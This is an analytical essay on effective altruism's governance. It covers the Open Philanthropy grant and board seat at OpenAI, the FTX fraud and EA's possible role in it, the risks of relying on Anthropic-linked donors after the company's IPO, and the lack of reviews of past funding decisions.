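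A critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts big investors, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money about a 26% chance of success. The same sum raises the chance from about 63% to 73% for a laboratory that can already afford 100 draws. The effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant therefore depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. Another critic cited figures implying that OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year was a large contribution.

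The insider rejected the analogy. At another AI company where this person had been a director, investors had been satisfied with an exciting story and modest progress. Forum users don't have OpenAI's accounts or records of its early talks with investors, which would settle much of this argument.

A commenter under *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* argued that the $30 million grant to OpenAI could be harmful overall if it sped up the race even slightly. Another replied that the work EAs had done at OpenAI probably had a far bigger effect than the grant. A full review would have to cover careers advice and hiring as well as grants, and include Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

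The board seat is harder to judge. After the directors failed to remove Altman for good, a critic on LessWrong called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. A defender pointed out that bettors had thought for a while that Altman might not return, and that the critic would probably have been satisfied if he hadn't. This is a fair warning against outcome bias. But some people had doubts from the beginning. In 2017, one member of the AI safety community wrote that they had met nobody in the community willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

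The missing review of the OpenAI grant is more likely due to secrecy than to crowding out. A forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the partnership had led to good changes at OpenAI, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented any discussion of them. This account is second-hand, though such agreements are normal for directors. An agreement like that would explain why Open Philanthropy didn't publish details, but the organization could still have said whether it considered the grant a success.

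Personal ties may have made a frank review awkward too. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and the researcher Paul Christiano. Both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. An internal reviewer of the grant would have been judging colleagues' friends and family, and no outsider had the authority to require a review.

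The subject became practical again in September 2026, when Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk over three years that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could help a great deal if it rose to the occasion. His statement does not discuss Open Philanthropy's earlier seat. Knowing what Karnofsky changed as a director, and what he tried but failed to change, would help people judge Christiano's chances of changing OpenAI.

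### Whether EA's ideas contributed to the fraud

The anonymous review of April 2024 is the fullest attempt by an insider to answer this. Its author thought the main cause of the fraud was the lack of regulation of crypto exchanges, which gave Bankman-Fried the means and opportunity. EA could have contributed to his motive, or helped him win the trust of the people he defrauded.

The author looked into Bankman-Fried's motives and gathered evidence that he was an unusually uncompromising utilitarian. He had defended a strict version of the theory in blog posts around 2012, and his mother, a law professor, wrote in a 2020 book that both her sons had become "take-no-prisoners utilitarians". But after the collapse he told a journalist that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. If that was true, his philosophy explains less of what he did. A false claim would be another reason to distrust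 anything he said about his motives. The author doubted that anyone would ever prove what they were.

Critics most often blame the idea of maximising expected value, which means choosing the option with the best average result even if it will probably fail. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet everything they have, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so a strict maximiser who thinks every extra dollar does equal good should keep betting. After ten bets, the average result is about 22% above the starting sum. But the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 840, and the average is high only because someone who wins all ten bets has 1,024 times the original stake.

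This explains how a sincere altruist could take bets that nearly always end in ruin. It does not explain theft, since the bets look much worse once the calculation includes customers' losses. FTX's failure could also have had a more ordinary cause. The review quoted Moskovitz, who saw a gambler "repeatedly doubling down to try to save his reputation and wealth".

A commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX* argued that FTX was a fraud committed by a group consisting mostly of EAs, partly on the basis of EA-style reasoning. The commenter calculated that EAs were responsible for more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, while making up about a millionth of the world's population and less than 0.1% of its startups.

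That calculation is much weaker than it looks, because it rests on one fraud and the commenter chose the group after learning who was guilty. The same method would make former Jane Street traders look just as dangerous. A careful count of the several other crypto-related crimes the commenter mentioned in and around EA would be better evidence.

Others blamed the way EA had promoted earning to give. In a spring 2024 thread, one user set out the case that the movement had encouraged Bankman-Fried to make money, accepted his donations and failed to criticise his recklessness. Defenders replied that 80,000 Hours had for years warned readers against harmful careers, and doubted that Bankman-Fried would have listened to more warnings. The April review still recommended explicitly telling people never to commit a crime.

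The author found clearer evidence about EA's effect on FTX's reputation. A profile by Sequoia, one of FTX's investors, had presented ethical behaviour as FTX's competitive advantage and called Bankman-Fried a utilitarian inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer. The profile's writer said he would rather trust his money to Bankman-Fried than to someone who shared his own libertarian views. EA's approval could have reassured customers in the same way. But most customers wanted to make money, and Bankman-Fried had other sources of good publicity, such as his political donations. The author concluded that EA had probably played a small part in FTX's reputation, mainly by helping to launch the FTX Foundation in late 2021.

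Further research could have tested this, for example by asking customers why they had trusted FTX. Instead, the discussion under the review turned largely to MacAskill. The first commenter thought the most important part of the story was TIME's article about the warnings he and others had received. Others debated whether he was silent because he feared a lawsuit. The author objected that MacAskill was not the key figure, because the decision to set up the foundation and any checks on FTX came months before his role in the foundation was announced.

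That thread is good evidence of crowding out on a small scale, since its readers were presented with a question about EA's influence but mostly discussed what one man had known. Their focus was understandable, because an accusation against a named person is easier to settle than a theory about the influence of ideas. Legal risk and honest disagreement also limited the examination. The author did not post the review for nearly a year and a half, and MacAskill and Ord disagreed about the causes of the fraud even after months of thought.

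Some critics asked whether FTX should lower people's trust in EA's estimates of risk. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who had missed the danger to the Future Fund were unlikely to be good at predicting dangers to humanity. Scott Alexander replied with a parody in which a newspaper dismisses a climate scientist's forecasts because he didn't predict the mass shooting that wounded him. One forum user thought a fairer comparison was a climate organisation that builds its headquarters on a flood plain and doesn't insure it.

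One commenter noted that nobody had made a bad forecast about FTX collapsing, because nobody had tried to forecast it. The Future Fund's staff depended on FTX and could have asked how it might fail. Their failure to ask should lower confidence in their general judgment, but it is little evidence about whether a particular argument about AI is right.

### Whether it is safe to depend on donors from one industry

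Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is about 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed since 2014. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also become rich, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

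Nobody knows how much of the money Anthropic employees say they will give away will go to EA causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* noted that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. But even a small share would make many organisations dependent on the price of one company's stock. Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, compared the mood in 2026 with that of 2022 and saw some of the same risks, with fears of an AI bubble replacing those of a crypto bubble.

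Fraud is a smaller worry this time, because a listed company must publish audited accounts. The greater danger is that the donors' interests will influence what organisations say about AI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a circle in which EA ranked AI safety as a top cause, its members joined AI companies, some of them became rich, and their donations now support organisations that evaluate those companies.

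A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* gave the example of campaigns to pause AI development. Donors with shares in an AI company have a financial reason not to fund them. Without being told to, members might stop arguing for a pause for fear of annoying those donors, and grantmakers might stop recommending the campaigns even to clients with no such shares.

The commenter proposed several precautions for money from people who still work at a leading AI company or hold much of their wealth in AI shares:

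- organisations could publish how much of their funding comes from such donors
- they could limit it to a fixed share of their budget
- those working on sensitive AI policy could refuse large gifts from these donors altogether
- other donors could guarantee such organisations several years of funding, and pay for critical reviews of work that affects the AI industry

It is unclear how many organisations have adopted any of these. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, partly addressed their own conflict of interest in 2025 by transferring their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it. But they have not named the nonprofit, and as the commenter pointed out, it may now have the same conflict.

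The question that the FTX scandal most likely crowded out is what abundant money does to a group whose members trust one another. In the spring of 2022, effective altruists were arguing openly about the effects of sudden wealth. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* lists seven widely read posts from March to May of that year, including one warning that people were pretending to care about EA causes to get grants and another warning that the money was attracting grift. It argues that the community never finished this discussion after FTX collapsed.

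But FTX's collapse also ended the flood of donations. Members had little reason to keep discussing how to handle it when grantees feared having to return money they had already spent. The debate might have faded even if Bankman-Fried had gone bankrupt honestly. One commenter thought members had also missed an important question, whether anyone was sure the money had been earned ethically.

The debate resumed when new money seemed likely. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a forum thread, asked how EA could prepare better than it had in 2022 and how to stop pro-Anthropic donors from distorting the community's beliefs. Insiders were discussing this well before *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) criticised the new wealth the day after the shares began trading. By contrast, they did not take up many of the questions about Bankman-Fried's past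 until a reporter raised them.

Honest disagreement explains some of the inaction. One commenter in the thread thought it "pretty unlikely" that Anthropic would go public in time to matter, and expected less than $1 billion for EA causes from a sale of employees' shares. That prediction has failed. Another sceptic, commenting on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, argued that rich donors usually run their own foundations, so there was no need for a big discussion until the money arrived. This may still prove right about the founders, but employees with a few million dollars each are more likely to rely on existing charities and advisers.

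Self-interest will probably discourage criticism of donors more from now on. A commenter who had known Bankman-Fried admitted that even after the crash he had been reluctant to insult him, in case Bankman-Fried became powerful again. If people found it hard to criticise a ruined donor, they will find it harder to criticise donors who are about to give.

### Whether good results came from good decisions

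Almost every account of the two scandals starts from something that went wrong, and nobody has a comparable account of decisions that went well. This makes it hard to tell whether the decisions behind the scandals were unusually bad. For example, knowing whether trustees checked donors who turned out to be honest would help show whether the problem was their normal procedure or an exception they made for Bankman-Fried because they misjudged him.

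FTX is an example of success without good management. Its stake in Anthropic became valuable enough to help repay customers, but the executive who took over in bankruptcy said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. The profit is not evidence that Bankman-Fried made decisions well.

In late 2023 Scott Alexander listed more than two dozen of EA's achievements, including about 200,000 lives saved. The commenter titotal objected that the list left out EA's help to OpenAI, which many people in AI considered a serious mistake. Others argued over how many items showed only that EAs had gained power, not that they had achieved something with it. One counted 3 out of 26, while another thought this was true of 8 of the 11 items about AI. Neither asked how the people behind the achievements had made their decisions.

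A scorecard would be difficult to make because the same decision could count as both a success for safety and a contribution to the AI race. For example, the list credits EA with developing a way of training AI models on human feedback, which many people consider the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Safety researchers wanted the method to make AI easier to control, but it also helped make a product so popular that other companies rushed to compete.

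Two commenters in the same discussion came closer to the question when they argued about CEA's board. One said that people linked to Leverage Research, a group that some members of EA distrusted, had once come close to controlling CEA. The other replied that the board had eventually appointed a good leader, and that this suggested the movement could correct itself. The first answered that this had happened mainly because CEA's chief executive left to help start Alameda. If so, CEA was lucky, and its trustees had less reason to be confident in their own oversight. But both commenters were working from memory, without the board's records.

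A proper test would ask people to judge a sample of old decisions, good and bad, from the documents available at the time, without knowing the results. Funders could do this with their own grants, but nobody in EA or AI safety appears to have published such an exercise. The scandals partly explain this, because they drew attention to failures, but funders had the records they needed for years before FTX collapsed. Nobody has a reason to demand an explanation for a successful decision, and a funder that reopened one would risk learning that it had been lucky.

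### Reviews that no scandal prompted

Later accounts of FTX mostly passed over how money affects people who have done nothing wrong. MacAskill (2022) had raised this question in May 2022, when FTX still looked sound. In *EA and the current funding situation*, he considered how the new money might damage the parts of EA's culture that made it valuable, or pay for projects that did harm. A later reader remembered him also warning that spending too little could be a mistake.

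But he was close to the donor when he wrote the essay. He was advising the Future Fund, and he thanked Beckstead, who ran it, for comments. The commenter who thought the 2022 debate had neglected the source of the money was discussing this essay in particular. So an insider's calm, well-informed review did not prevent the most important mistake.

In the second example, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people who knew Open Philanthropy from the inside to prove him wrong. He believed that before ChatGPT, the organization had expected human-level AI to be about 30 years away and put the chance of AI ruining humanity below 10%. He thought both estimates were badly wrong and had determined which projects got money. To change his mind, someone would have to show that people with more alarming views had held real power over substantial funding, not just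 that they had been allowed to disagree.

A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy accepted the two estimates as a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020, but didn't think they had much effect on technical grants, since grantmakers concentrate on the possibility that AI will arrive soon, where they have a better chance of affecting the outcome. The researcher also remembered Open Philanthropy's staff refusing to reveal their own views so that grantees wouldn't adopt them.

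Others gave evidence of what had happened in private. One recalled a confidential event in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took the possibility of rapid progress seriously but wanted to keep this secret, for fear of encouraging others to build AI. Another, who had helped with an Open Philanthropy report that predicted faster progress, said its basic model had existed since at least December 2021, although the report came out two months after ChatGPT and so could look like a convenient change of mind.

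These replies are informative partly because nobody feared a lawsuit. They also address whether the beliefs guiding a funder's grants were accurate and who could overrule them, which the investigations after FTX and the OpenAI crisis did not. A wrong estimate of how soon AI will arrive could misdirect far more money than a careless check on a donor.

Still, this was a forum thread, not a formal review. Both sides had an interest in the answer: Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute that sought money from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's defenders had worked with it or received its grants. Nobody published the grant records that would show whether its estimates had changed any decisions. The researcher thought Open Philanthropy looked good in retrospect because it had put serious effort into AI when most people considered the subject remote, while Yudkowsky judged the same years by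 how far its estimates fell short of his own.

### What the scandals made possible

Governance would arguably have received even less attention without the scandals. Before FTX collapsed, the Future Fund ran an open competition for project ideas. A forum user later pointed out that anyone could have proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's businesses, and that, as far as the user knew, nobody had. Members had also spent hundreds of hours on the criticism contests that Bensinger mentioned under Kagan's post, but neither those contests nor the Future Fund's competition led the movement to examine its largest new donor.

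Some people had already raised the subject, including Carla Zoe Cremer, who proposed legal and financial protection for whistleblowers months before the bankruptcy. The scandal added pressure to act, and EV then made changes that its own leaders considered overdue. The people preparing for Anthropic's money could also learn from what happened in 2022. One of the questions in *Possible Anthropic billionaires* starts from the failure to prepare for FTX's donations, and a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed precautions against the danger of relying on such donors.

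Reardon argued that the effective altruism (EA) movement had already been becoming more professional and more focused on AI, and that FTX sped up both changes. Building a separate AI safety field had been an experiment, but it became "the only lifeboat in a storm", and few people were left to work on EA's broader questions. A reader who works on other causes agreed that taking part in EA had become less useful for people like them, and thought those were the members best placed to notice if EA was making a mistake about AI.

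Another reader disputed the claim that money for other causes had dried up. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, and Coefficient Giving had more than doubled its support for the charity evaluator GiveWell for 2026. The first reader conceded overstating the point about funding. But the growth in donations doesn't resolve the other complaint, that someone working on global poverty or animal welfare now finds fewer people at EA conferences who can help with their work or question the movement's priorities.
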